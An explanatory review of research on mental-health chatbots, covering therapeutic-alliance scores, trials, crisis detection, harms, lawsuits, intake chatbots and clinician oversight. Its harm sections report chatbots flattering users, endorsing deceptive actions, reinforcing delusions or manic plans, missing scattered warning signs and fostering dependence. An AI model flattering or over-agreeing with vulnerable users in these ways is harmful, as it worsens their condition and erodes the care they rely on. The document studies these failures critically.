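| Woebot and I respect each other | 4.20 |
| I believe Woebot likes me | 3.89 |
| My work with Woebot will help me change in the ways I hope to | 3.28 |
| The sessions have given me a clearer idea of how I could change | 2.53 |

Users rated their bond with the chatbot 3.84 on average, close to the 4.0 that patients in individual CBT gave their therapists and the 3.8 from group CBT. They gave much lower ratings to statements about whether the sessions were helping them change.

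Woebot and Wysa were both rule-based programs at the time. *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* (Beatty, Malik and colleagues, 2022) reports an average bond score of 3.98 from Wysa users. If a scripted program can match a therapist on this questionnaire within a week, the questionnaire probably doesn't capture much of what separates a scripted program from a generative one, or either from a person.

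Both studies also counted only people who chose to answer. About one in five eligible Woebot users did, and only 1,205 of the 67,215 people invited from Wysa were included in the analysis. People who found the app useless and deleted it on the first day gave no rating. The comparison figures came from other researchers' studies, including one with 26 patients in group CBT. Each team included employees of the company that made the app it studied.

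The statements change meaning when they refer to a program. A patient who agrees that "my therapist likes me" may be right or wrong, but a user who agrees that Woebot likes her is describing an impression, since the program has no view of her. The impression may still be useful. One Wysa user called the program "the only person that helps me", which is a sign that it gave real comfort and that the user had little help elsewhere.

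Agreement on goals is harder to interpret. A client and therapist may disagree about what the problem is, argue about it, and settle on a goal they both accept. A high score for shared goals then reflects that work. A sycophantic chatbot would get the same score by adopting whatever goal the user proposes. In *From Alliance to Nexus*, Brünahl (2026) argues for rethinking the therapeutic relationship in digital care.

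In the Kai trial, students who felt a stronger alliance used the chatbot more and improved more. As with Ash, students may have felt warmly towards the chatbot because they were getting better. Shoshani describes Kai as a "transitional bridge" to human relationships, and told HCPLive that it is not a therapist. The comparison with the group leaders is slightly biased towards Kai, because each psychologist divided their attention among 20 students and Kai did not.

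To test whether the bond itself helps, researchers could give two groups the same exercises through the same chatbot, making it warm with one group and merely polite with the other. If the warm version produced a stronger alliance without improving symptoms more, developers could stop treating alliance scores as a sign that their product works.

### What a human guide adds

Researchers have long compared guided digital programmes with unguided ones. For example, two groups might take the same online CBT course, while a coach phones each person in one group for ten minutes a week to ask how it is going. Since the lessons are identical, any difference between the groups comes from the coach. This tests what a person contributes more cleanly than comparing a chatbot with a therapist, because those two differ in almost every way.

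The clearest difference is in how many people continue with treatment. Beatty and colleagues cite research in which people adhere poorly to digital programmes, especially smartphone programmes with little or no support from a therapist. They suggest that a weak therapeutic alliance may be one reason, and note that adding human support makes a programme more expensive and harder to scale. Chatbots are meant to provide the benefit of that support without the expense.

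In the trial of the chatbot Kai, 61% of its users were still active in the last week, without a coach. In group therapy, 71.9% of students attended at least 10 of the 12 sessions. These are different measures, but Kai seems to have kept students involved almost as well as fixed appointments with a psychologist did. All the students received academic credit for taking part, which may have raised both figures.

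In the Limbic Care trial, the extra time that people spent with the chatbot brought no extra improvement. So a chatbot may replace a coach's work of getting people to come back, but still lack something else that a coach provides. For example, a coach might notice that a client has skipped the same exercise three weeks running and ask what is frightening about it.

Researchers could test one chatbot with and without a short weekly call from a person. Kai's clinicians did not provide this regular contact. They became involved only when software flagged a danger.

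### The missing comparison

A person choosing between a chatbot and a therapist most needs a trial that compares a chatbot with individual therapy, delivered by competent therapists to patients with a diagnosed disorder. None of the trials described so far made that comparison. The closest are the Kai trial, with its large groups and mildly distressed students, and an earlier trial that found four weeks of Woebot no worse than a clinician-led CBT group at reducing depression. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, which reviewed the Woebot trial, notes that it reported no significance testing, so its finding is weak.

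Most research on language models in mental-health care has tested whether they can do a task, such as detecting signs of depression in text. *It's Not Only Attention We Need*, a review of 55 papers, found 37 of this kind. Only four measured effects on treatment, and only two of those included patients with a diagnosis.

A good trial would be hard to run. Detecting a small difference between treatments would take about 400 patients per group. Ten sessions for each patient in the human-therapy group would come to 4,000 hours, or about $570,000 at the average American private rate. The trial would need many therapists, so that one unusually good or bad therapist could not decide the result. Raters would also have to score a sample of the therapists' sessions to make sure the chatbot was not being compared with poor therapy.

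A trial comparing a chatbot with human therapists would also need a third group on a waiting list, because human-led treatment can fail, as the Kai trial showed. Keeping patients with a diagnosed disorder waiting for months is hard to justify, so the wait would have to be short, or the third group would have to get the usual care from a family doctor. Patients would know which treatment they had received, so interviewers who did not know should assess the symptoms.

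Even if chatbots and therapists did equally well on average, some patients could do much better with one than the other. Judging by session ratings, a chatbot would probably do best with people whose problems fit a standard exercise, and worst with those who need the treatment adapted to them. The trial would have to be even larger to detect these differences.

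## Harms, and the claim that a chatbot is better than nothing

Supporters of chatbots can answer that the missing trial matters little, because for most users the alternative to a chatbot is no care at all, rather than a good therapist. These users cannot afford therapy, face a wait of months or would never go. On this view, a chatbot that is much worse than a good therapist is still worth offering if it leaves its users better off than no care would.

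Going without care can be bad for people. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a survey of more than 14,000 people about NHS community mental-health services, in which 42% said their mental health had deteriorated while they waited. Some would have got worse anyway, but even modest help during the wait would be worth having.

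However, the alternative to a chatbot is seldom nothing. A person without a therapist can still use a free workbook, and in the Limbic Care trial the workbook reduced symptoms as much as the chatbot did. Companies also invite comparison with therapists rather than self-help books. *Waiting for a digital therapist* points out that Woebot's website advertised the absence of "appointments or waiting rooms".

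### The claim as a sum

A chatbot can help people who have no other care, draw some people away from better care, and harm some people directly. Its average effect per user is:

(share with no alternative × benefit to them) − (share who give up better care × their loss) − harm

Harm here is averaged over all users, after subtracting any harm the chatbot prevents. For simplicity, the formula assumes the chatbot has no other effect on the remaining users, such as those who see a therapist and use it between sessions.

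The table shows the calculation for two groups of users. The unit is a day of full health, and 365 of these make one quality-adjusted life year. All the inputs are invented.

| | Mostly people without care | Many people with care |
|---|---|---|
| Share with no alternative | 60% | 25% |
| Benefit to each of them | 4 days | 4 days |
| Share who give up better care | 5% | 15% |
| Loss to each of them | 8 days | 8 days |
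| Harm, averaged over all users | 0.2 days | 0.2 days |
| **Net effect per user** | **+1.8 days** | **−0.4 days** |

Only the two shares differ between the columns, so they account for one result being a gain and the other a loss. In the right-hand column, removing the harm would still leave a loss of 0.2 days. Cutting the share who give up better care to 5% would turn the loss into a gain of 0.4 days, and raising the share with no alternative to 60% would turn it into a gain of 1.0 days.

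A much larger harm, averaging 2.0 days per user, would also reverse the left-hand column, and a small risk of death would be enough to cause it. If each death took away 40 years of full health, or 14,600 days, one extra death for every 7,300 users would cancel the whole benefit. Trials so far have been too small to detect such a risk. To rule it out, by the usual rule of thumb, researchers would have to follow about 21,900 users and find no death due to the chatbot. Only 106 people were assigned to Therabot.

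### Who the users are

In trials, generative chatbots lowered depression scores by about 2.5 to 3.5 points over three or four weeks compared with no treatment, though such effects tend to shrink after treatment ends.

The shares are much less certain. In the survey of Ash users, 26.3% had never seen a mental-health professional, close to the 25% in the right-hand column. But many of the others may no longer be able to find or afford a therapist, so the share with no alternative could be much higher. Peart and colleagues cite a survey of 2,000 British adults for the charity Mental Health UK, in which 37% had used a chatbot to support their mental health or well-being. Of these, 24% cited long waits for support as a reason and 41% cited ease of access.

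Gallup found that 14% of recent users of AI for health information said they had skipped a visit to a provider because of it. This is the nearest figure for how many people give up better care, though skipping one appointment usually does less harm than abandoning therapy. Users of Kai also became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy. Estimates for patients are largely missing, according to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of people seeking psychotherapy at a German clinic. Researchers could offer a chatbot to a random half of a therapy waiting list and count how many people in each half still took up their place.

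### Twenty-two kinds of harm

Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, sifted 3,137 articles and kept 119. In the 32 that discuss harm in general terms, they counted 22 kinds, from false information and prejudice to the sudden shutdown of a chatbot on which someone depends. The evidence behind the list varies a great deal:

| Topic | Articles | Main kind of evidence |
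|---|---|---|
| Harm in general | 32 | Argument |
| Use for mental-health support | 29 | Tests of replies to invented cases (18 articles) |
| Emotional dependence | 36 | Surveys that show correlations (19 articles) |
| Leaving one's thinking to a chatbot | 15 | Correlations and a few experiments |
| Delusions and psychosis | 7 | Argument (6 articles) |

The strongest evidence of harm concerns people who hand mental work such as essay-writing to a chatbot and then do worse on their own, which has little to do with counselling. Diel and colleagues found no good measure of how often the harms that matter most in counselling occur, and no research on whether bad replies worsen users' mental health. Some users may ignore a bad reply.

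The reviewers searched only for harms and did not grade the quality of the studies, so their review cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than good. It does show that nobody yet has a reliable estimate of the harm.

### Missed crises

The latest tests of general-purpose models give very different impressions of how well they respond to a person in danger. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play patients in 200 scenarios, with conversations of up to 20 turns. Some scenarios involved suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse, and others involved no risk. The researchers tested 33 models in 125 combinations of model, instructions and settings, and another model scored the replies. Its scores matched the clinicians' agreed ratings on 94.2% of items, whereas pairs of clinicians matched each other on 89.4%. Two of the lead researchers were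 affiliated with the company Kivira Health, and one of them has since moved to OpenAI.

Scores for handling risk ranged from 52 to 96 out of 100, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. Almost every model showed sound judgement, and the average on that part of the test was 99.8. The models were weaker at exploring the risk, for example by asking about the person's circumstances and what might protect them. They averaged 79.9 on this part, and the worst combination scored 22.1.

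The patients in K-Bench were talking about their mental health, but many people mention distress in passing while asking for something else. Peart and colleagues wrote an everyday conversation of 21 messages, with requests such as help replying to a friend and ideas for cooking with pasta and an egg. They added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, each mild alone but worrying together. In some versions all five signs came in the last message, and in others they were spread through the conversation. Three experienced mental-health support workers decided what a good reply would be in each of nine scenarios. In some, the chatbot only had to suggest support gently, while in others it had to put the task aside.

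The table shows how often the models met the support workers' standard in more than 7,400 conversations.

| Models | Signs all in one message | Signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4, Llama 4 Maverick | 26–59% | 3–6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 | 68–97% | 59–87% |

GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score in K-Bench, yet it met the standard in at most 6% of the conversations with scattered signs. A model can respond well when someone talks openly about a crisis and still miss the same crisis behind a request for a recipe. Real people often disclose little at a time, even to a professional. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 35 consultations with British family doctors, in which only four patients raised everything they had meant to discuss.

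The standard came from three people, and others might set it differently. In another study, three psychiatrists who rated the same 360 chatbot replies agreed poorly, partly because some cared more about safety and others about keeping the person engaged.

A user whose warning sign is missed by a chatbot is also not always worse off than she would have been without it. If a woman who tells nobody about her low mood mentions it to a chatbot while asking about a recipe, and the chatbot carries on with the recipe, she may be no worse off than if she had cooked without it. But she is worse off if she would otherwise have told a friend who would have noticed, or if she takes the chatbot's cheerful reply to mean that nothing is wrong.

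### Agreement and delusions

Some chatbot replies can leave a person worse off than no reply would. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for such replies in 810 simulated conversations, as described in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*. *Nature Medicine* published the audit on 7 August, according to *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* in Becker's Behavioral Health.

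A language model simulated 30 kinds of user, each combining one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) with one of six aims, such as getting approval for a risky plan or having a belief confirmed. Each simulated user had three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine models. Another model rated the replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

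Ratings were worst for users with psychosis or mania and best for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder, and they got worse as conversations went on. Suppose a man who has slept three hours a night for a week writes that he has never felt so alive and wants to put his savings into a new business. An enthusiastic reply would suit many people with a plan, but if he is entering a manic episode, it encourages behaviour that will hurt him, and his next message will probably be bolder. When the researchers replaced the first seriously worrying reply with a calmer one, the model's later replies were better for at least five more turns. Developers could therefore prevent some bad replies by catching the first one.

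Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average (1.02) and Grok 4 the highest.

The audit shows what can go wrong but not how often, because the simulated users had instructions to provoke bad replies and the models ran without the safety software used in consumer products. The ratings were also uncertain, since they correlated only moderately with those of clinicians (r = 0.49), although two clinicians agreed with each other even less (0.41). The first author is a paid consultant to Microsoft AI, where the senior author works, and the audit did not test Microsoft's own chatbot, Copilot.

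Over-agreement affects ordinary users too. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which 11 widely used models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. Bockting and colleagues report that flattering replies also made users more confident in their own beliefs and less willing to repair conflicts. A person who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister may therefore become more certain that she is right and less likely to phone her sister.

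It is still unclear whether chatbots cause delusions. Diel and colleagues found only one article that tested the idea, and it tested models' replies to simulated users. The models reinforced delusions more when users hinted at them than when users stated them openly. People in the early stages of psychosis also type their delusions into search engines, so some of the people who describe delusions to a chatbot were already ill. But a chatbot, unlike a search engine, can elaborate on the user's own idea for hours.

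### Dependence

Lonely and depressed people are more likely to depend heavily on chatbots, but researchers disagree about what causes what. In a four-week trial with 981 participants, people who chose to use a chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and socialised less. The trial also randomly assigned people to different kinds of use, which made no significant difference, according to Diel and colleagues. That suggests the heavy users differed from the others to begin with. Similarly, in a study of 3,843 adolescents at two points in time, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but not the reverse.

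If this is right, distress partly causes dependence, and those most at risk are the people the better-than-nothing argument is about. A chatbot might still prolong their isolation by making it easier to bear. The commentary *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (2026) proposes that flattery weakens people's ability to correct themselves and keeps them coming back.

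Measuring dependence is also difficult. One study classed 76% of regular users as lightly to moderately dependent, but many questionnaires in this field adapt questions about smartphone or internet addiction, and no one has checked them against clinical assessments. Strong attachment carries at least one clear risk, which is that the chatbot may shut down. A client whose therapist retires usually gets notice and a referral. After the companion chatbot Soulmate shut down, some users described something like the death of a loved one.

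### How many people are affected

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.07%, including some of the same users, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show signs of unusually strong attachment to the chatbot. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculates that, with 800 million weekly users, the first two figures come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

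These people are at risk, but the figures do not show that ChatGPT caused the risk. Even if ChatGPT replied well to 99% of the 1.2 million, 12,000 people a week would get a poor reply. OpenAI reported that an update in October 2025 raised the share of acceptable replies from 77% to 91% in deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI judged the replies by its own rules, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies.

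Users report both benefits and harms. In the Mental Health UK survey, 66% of those who had used chatbots for their mental health found them beneficial, and 20% said a chatbot had helped them avoid a possible crisis. But 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide, and 9% said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. Both sets of answers are uncertain because nobody can know what would have happened without the chatbot, but 9% is too many to dismiss as isolated cases.

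The parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI in August 2025, and in January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle several families' suits over teenagers' suicides. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports on a later suit in which a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* covers a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says the chatbot worsened his delusions.

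Eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful, and of using flattery and imitated emotion to build dependency. Private plaintiffs brought four more cases on the same day. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group whose lawyers represent the plaintiffs. Florida had filed a suit similar to the states' in June, and California has combined many of the earlier private cases into a single proceeding.

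These complaints are allegations, and a settlement does not establish what caused a death. The complaints also cannot be used to estimate a rate of harm, because people whom a chatbot helped do not appear in court records.

### Safety alerts in trials

Trials can at least count how often users seem to be in danger. In the pilot study of Ash, detectors flagged 76 sessions, or about 1%. In a second paper on that pilot, *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that users in every flagged session received details of crisis lines or emergency services. They had reviewed 1,808 user records and kept 305, excluding users who did not qualify or had provided too little data.

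Spring Health, a mental-health company, tested a different chatbot on 125 adults for two weeks. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10 of them (8%) triggered an alert. Five alerts concerned possible harm to the user, two possible harm to others and three possible harm from others. Clinicians reviewed each alert within two hours and found that none needed a phone call. The alerts about harm to the user involved problems such as panic attacks or feeling like a burden, but no suicidal thoughts.

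The alert rates in the two pilots are closer than they look, because the Ash rate is per session and the Spring Health rate is per person. Participants in the Spring Health pilot had a median of seven sessions each, or about 875 in all, so its ten alerts also came to roughly 1% of sessions. In the Ash pilot, up to 25% of users could have triggered an alert if each flagged session came from a different person.

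We can learn little from either figure about the people at greatest risk, because both pilots excluded those with active or recent suicidal thoughts. Spring Health also excluded anyone in therapy or with a serious mental illness, and only 184 of the 3,406 people who completed its screening were eligible. Employees of the companies took part in both studies. An alert is a sign of risk, not evidence that the chatbot caused it. To estimate harm, researchers would need to compare how many people get into danger with and without a chatbot.

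### What the public thinks

Americans are more likely to think that chatbots hurt people with depression than help them, according to a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026 (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*).

| Problem | Think chatbots mostly help | Think chatbots mostly hurt | Think neither, or are unsure |
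|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 22% | 29% | 49% |
| Depression | 17% | 36% | 47% |
| Loneliness | 19% | 39% | 41% |

Adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support more than older people do, but more of these younger adults think chatbots hurt people with depression (41%) than think they help (23%). Among people aged 65 and over, 46% are unsure.

The survey measures opinion about other people's use, and news of the lawsuits may have shaped that opinion. It also did not specify an alternative, so someone who thinks a chatbot hurts depressed people compared with seeing a therapist might still think it better than nothing. People who have used chatbots for their own mental health are much more positive. In KFF's poll, 85% were at least somewhat satisfied. But people who had bad experiences may have stopped using them, and satisfaction is a poor measure of benefit when a chatbot tends to agree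 with its users.

### Would purpose-built chatbots reduce the harm?

Supporters of purpose-built chatbots argue that people already confide in ChatGPT and will keep doing so, and that a safer product would therefore reduce harm. In the Mental Health UK survey, two thirds of users had turned to a general-purpose assistant. On this argument, a purpose-built chatbot should be compared with ChatGPT rather than with no help, and it can be an improvement even if it has some faults.

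The argument for a purpose-built chatbot requires that people switch to it from a general-purpose one. Suppose that in a year 5% of people who use a general-purpose chatbot for support get a harmful reply, compared with 2% of those who use a purpose-built one. If 1,000 people switch, 30 fewer get a harmful reply. But if advertising also attracts 2,000 people who had used neither, 40 of them get one, so the total rises by 10. Those 2,000 may also benefit, so whether they are better off depends on how the benefits compare with the harms.

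Purpose-built chatbots must also actually be safer, and the evidence on that is mixed. Ash's model gave acceptable replies to 87.7% of difficult test messages, and its safety software blocked all the rest. Moore and colleagues, whose earlier study supplied the test, found that general-purpose models gave inappropriate replies at least 20% of the time on average. But Ash's makers helped to run the newer study, and the general-purpose models in the older one are out of date. In K-Bench, instructions to act as a therapist mainly helped weaker models, so a company that adds them to one of the best general-purpose models may gain little safety. Diel and colleagues also cite an evaluation of popular therapy chatbots on OpenAI's platform, most of which scored poorly at assessing risk.

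A purpose-built chatbot that turns away people with suicidal thoughts will have a better safety record, but some of those people will go back to a general-purpose one. Improvements to general-purpose models would reach them too. The case for a purpose-built chatbot is therefore stronger if it can handle a crisis and bring in a human than if it excludes the people most likely to have a crisis.

### Therapists also harm people

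Human care fails people too. In Moore and colleagues' study, therapists who took the same test gave inappropriate replies 7% of the time. Peart and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental-health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at the last contact. Suicide is rare and hard to predict, and far more patients appear to be at low risk than at high risk, so many deaths occur among those who seemed safe, even when staff are careful.

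Therapists make mistakes too, which is a good reason not to demand that chatbots never fail. It is weaker support for the claim that chatbots are better than nothing, because a person with no therapist is not exposed to a therapist's mistakes. For someone who could see a therapist, the comparison has to include the benefits of therapy as well as its harms, and that requires the trial that nobody has run.

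Failures by therapists and chatbots also differ in scale and accountability. A bad therapist harms dozens of clients at a time, while a fault in a popular model can reach millions of people within days, although the developer can also correct it for all of them at once. A client can complain to a licensing board, which can stop a therapist from practising. Chatbot users have no equivalent, although several American states have passed laws restricting the use of AI in mental-health care.

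## Chatbots used alongside human therapists

When a licensed therapist uses a chatbot as part of treatment, the client has someone to hold responsible. Therapists and chatbots can divide the work in four ways:

| Use | What the chatbot does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Collects the details a service needs for a referral | Assesses and treats the client |
| Bridge to therapy | Talks with people who have no therapist and may suggest one | Nothing until the person gets in touch |
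| Between sessions or during a wait | Guides homework and practice | Sets the homework and leads the therapy |
| Chatbot-led treatment | Leads the sessions | Reviews them and can take over |

### Intake chatbots

People in England can refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies, often through a form on the local service's website. Limbic, the company behind Limbic Care, also makes Limbic Access, a chatbot for referrals rather than counselling, which opens on these websites and collects the same information as the form through conversation. It checks whether the person is eligible and asks the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 questions, which a clinician would otherwise ask at the first appointment.

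In 2024 a team led by Johanna Habicht, a researcher at Limbic, published a study of the chatbot's effect on referrals in *Nature Medicine*. The team used national data on about 129,400 patients at 28 services, matching 14 that had introduced the chatbot with 14 that had an online form but no chatbot. The Mental Elf reports that the matching took account of referral numbers, recovery rates and waiting times. The researchers compared referrals in the three months before each launch with the three months after it.

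Referrals rose by 15% at the services with the chatbot and by 6% at the others. Limbic's *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI* reports larger increases for some minorities: 39% among Asian or Asian British people, 40% among Black or Black British people and 179% among non-binary people.

This study is the most direct test of whether a chatbot lowers barriers to human care, because it measured how many people asked a human service for help. Official statistics recorded everyone who made a referral, with or without the chatbot. NHS therapy is free, so the chatbot cannot have attracted people by lowering the price.

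Comments that 42,332 patients left after using the chatbot suggest why it might have worked. Patients most often praised its convenience. Bisexual and non-binary patients were more likely than others to mention that no human was involved. Asian and Black patients were more likely to write that the questions had made them realise they needed help. That realisation could matter a great deal, since people most commonly go without treatment because they see no need for it.

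However, Sin (2024), in *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals*, points out that the online form had no human involved either, so privacy cannot easily explain why the chatbot did better. Sin suggests that the chatbot's encouraging prompts may have kept people from giving up on a long list of questions. If so, the study shows the value of a friendlier form more than that of a nonjudgmental listener.

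The services also chose whether to adopt the chatbot, and those that did may have been better at attracting patients in other ways. Few patients are non-binary, so a modest number of extra referrals can produce a very large percentage increase. Some of the rise among minorities may reflect better records, if the chatbot got more people to answer questions about their identity than the old forms did.

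The researchers found that about the same share of referred patients had an assessment with the chatbot as without it. But Sin asks what happened to the extra patients after assessment, and warns that the chatbot may only move the bottleneck to a later stage of care. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*, an observational study of 64,862 patients at nine services, links the chatbot with shorter waits, fewer dropouts and better recovery rates. Some of the study's researchers developed and sold the chatbot.

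In 2025 NICE, the body that advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use, considered Limbic Access and a similar product from Wysa. Its committee noted that most of the evidence came from the companies or from researchers affiliated with them, but it allowed services to use both products for three years while the companies gather more. Even if the products saved no staff time, a gain of only 0.0003 quality-adjusted life years per referral would justify the licence fee. This is less than three hours of full health, which NICE values at £6.

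### Do chatbots lead people to a therapist?

A conversation with an intake chatbot ends in a referral, whereas Ash and ChatGPT can only suggest that a user contact someone. Brocki and colleagues hoped that people who got used to confiding in Serena would go on to see a human therapist.

In KFF's poll, 42% of the people who had used AI for their mental health said they followed up with a mental-health professional. This group had only 234 people, so the true share could be anywhere from about 34% to 50%. The figure does not show that using AI led them to see a professional. Some may already have had a therapist or an appointment, and people troubled enough to ask a chatbot for help may be more likely than average to see a professional.

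To estimate how using AI affected whether people saw a professional, KFF would have needed a comparison group of equally troubled people who had not used it. If 30% of that group had seen a professional, AI might have led 12 in every 100 users to see one. If 50% had, AI might have kept eight in every 100 users from doing so.

Young adults who use AI for their mental health are about as likely as users of all ages to see a professional afterwards. Of all adults under 30, 28% had used AI this way and 16% had used it and not seen a professional afterwards, so about 57% of the young users did not follow up. The figure for users of all ages was 58%. The 16% is more than twice the share among people aged 50 and over, mostly because more young adults use AI.

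The Limbic Care trial gives better evidence because it randomly assigned people to a chatbot or a workbook. McFadyen and colleagues asked participants before and after the six weeks how likely they were to arrange to see a therapist in the next three months. The average rating rose by about half a point in both groups. The groups differed by 0.04 points, with a confidence interval from 0.24 points in one direction to 0.16 in the other. The chatbot therefore made people no more interested in therapy than the workbook did. Both products may have raised interest a little, or the rise may have come from answering questions about symptoms for six weeks.

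In the Kai trial, by contrast, students who used the chatbot became less likely to say that they intended to seek traditional therapy. Both trials recorded intentions rather than appointments, so there is little reason yet to assume that a chatbot leads people to therapy unless it is connected to a service that can accept them.

### Homework and waiting lists

Clients who do more of their CBT homework tend to improve more, but many leave it unfinished. A client might write on a worksheet that her manager ignored her one morning, then stop because she can't think of another explanation. A chatbot could ask what else the manager was dealing with that morning.

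Habicht, Dina and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement*, studied 244 patients in online CBT groups at five NHS services. Clinicians offered every patient Limbic Care, an app that ran on GPT-4 at the time, for doing the exercises they set. The 150 patients who used it had the same group sessions as the 94 who used ordinary worksheets. The table compares the app users with the others, in percentage points.

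| Outcome | App users compared with worksheet users |
|---|---|
| Sessions missed | 15 points lower |
| Dropped out of therapy | 23 points lower |
| Improved reliably (by at least 6 points on the PHQ-9 or 4 on the GAD-7) | 21 points higher |
| Recovered (fell below the cutoff for a clinical case) | 25 points higher |

These differences are very large, but the patients chose whether to use the app, and those who download an app for extra practice are probably more committed to therapy from the start. Clinicians also introduced the app in the first session, so patients who dropped out soon afterwards had little time to start using it and were likely to end up in the worksheet group.

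The data that McFadyen and colleagues used to plan their trial give some indication of how much this matters. They compared 147 NHS patients who had used Limbic Care with 93 who had not, leaving out anyone with fewer than two treatment appointments. The gap in missed appointments was only 6 points, and app users improved by 0.8 points more on the GAD-7. In the randomised trial, the app did no better than a workbook at reducing symptoms, although participants had no therapist to set exercises or ask about them.

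Among app users, patients who completed more exercises attended more sessions and recovered more often, but patients who stay in therapy longer also have more time to complete exercises. The number of exercises explained only about 3% to 5% of the variation in recovery and improvement. By the sixth week, just 19% of patients were still using the app, so it seems unlikely to account for most of the difference in results. Habicht and colleagues estimate that the app is worth £228 per patient to the NHS, but this assumes that it caused the entire rise in recovery. They call for a randomised trial.

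The researchers also asked 113 people from outside the clinics to use the app for four weeks. Thirty said it gave them more awareness or clarity about their problems, and 23 said it taught them coping techniques. One felt "more empowered to talk to my doctor and partner" about low mood, so the app may help some people open up to others even if it does not do so on average.

There is less evidence about chatbots for people on a waiting list. Limbic designed its app partly for them, and the six weeks of the randomised trial were meant to resemble a typical wait, but the trial excluded anyone who was waiting for therapy. People who know they will see a therapist in three months may use a chatbot differently. They might start therapy better prepared, or give up their place because they feel slightly better. Evidence on young people in treatment is also thin. *Digital Conversational Agents for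 the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* covers ten studies, and only one of the chatbots in them was clearly part of a system of care.

A chatbot can also undermine therapy. Suppose a man with health anxiety agrees with his therapist to stop seeking reassurance about his heart. At 2 a.m. he describes a flutter to ChatGPT, which kindly replies that it is probably nothing. He feels better for an hour, but he has repeated the habit he is trying to break. A chatbot given the treatment plan could help him wait without seeking reassurance. In the NHS study, clinicians chose the exercises in the app, which reduces this risk, but therapists have no such control over the general-purpose chatbots their clients use privately.

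### Chatbot-led treatment with clinician oversight

In August 2026 Limbic announced Unpacked, a service in which the chatbot leads the treatment. The chatbot is a voice agent that phones patients at scheduled times for 20-minute CBT sessions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. The service is for Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety who are enrolled in the ACCESS programme. Clinicians employed by Limbic remain responsible for the patients. They review each patient's progress and session content, receive real-time safety alerts, and can adjust the treatment or take over.

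The service works on a landline, so it could reach older people who have no smartphone or would not use an app. The scheduled call also gives patients an appointment, which most chatbots do not. Limbic will collect outcome and safety data while running the service under an FDA pilot, so patients are receiving it before there is evidence that this version works.

The closest published evidence comes from a programme by another company, ieso Digital Health. *Combining Artificial Intelligence and Human Support in Mental Health* (Palmer, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI-driven programme for anxiety, with clinician oversight and support for users, was about as effective as care delivered by humans. The study compared its results with outside data instead of randomly assigning participants, and most of the researchers worked for ieso. The chatbot delivered text that clinicians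 had written, so the result may not apply to a generative voice agent.

The value of the oversight depends on how many patients each clinician has. Suppose a clinician spends 30 hours a week on supervision and each patient has one session a week. If 1% of sessions trigger an alert, as in the Ash pilot, and each alert takes half an hour to handle, alerts take 0.3 minutes per patient per week. If the clinician also reviews sessions and finds that 5% of patients each week need a 20-minute call, the calls add one minute per patient.

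The rest depends on how the clinician reviews a session. Twenty minutes of speech is about 3,000 words, which takes 12 minutes to read. The last column gives the cost of the clinician's time for a 12-week course at $143 an hour, the average rate American therapists charge.

| What the clinician reviews | Minutes per patient per week | Patients per clinician | Cost per course |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recording of every session | 21.3 | 84 | $609 |
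| A transcript of every session | 13.3 | 135 | $380 |
| A three-minute summary of every session | 4.3 | 418 | $123 |
| Alerts only | 0.3 | 6,000 | $9 |

A therapist who saw each patient for an hour a week would have 30 patients in the same time.

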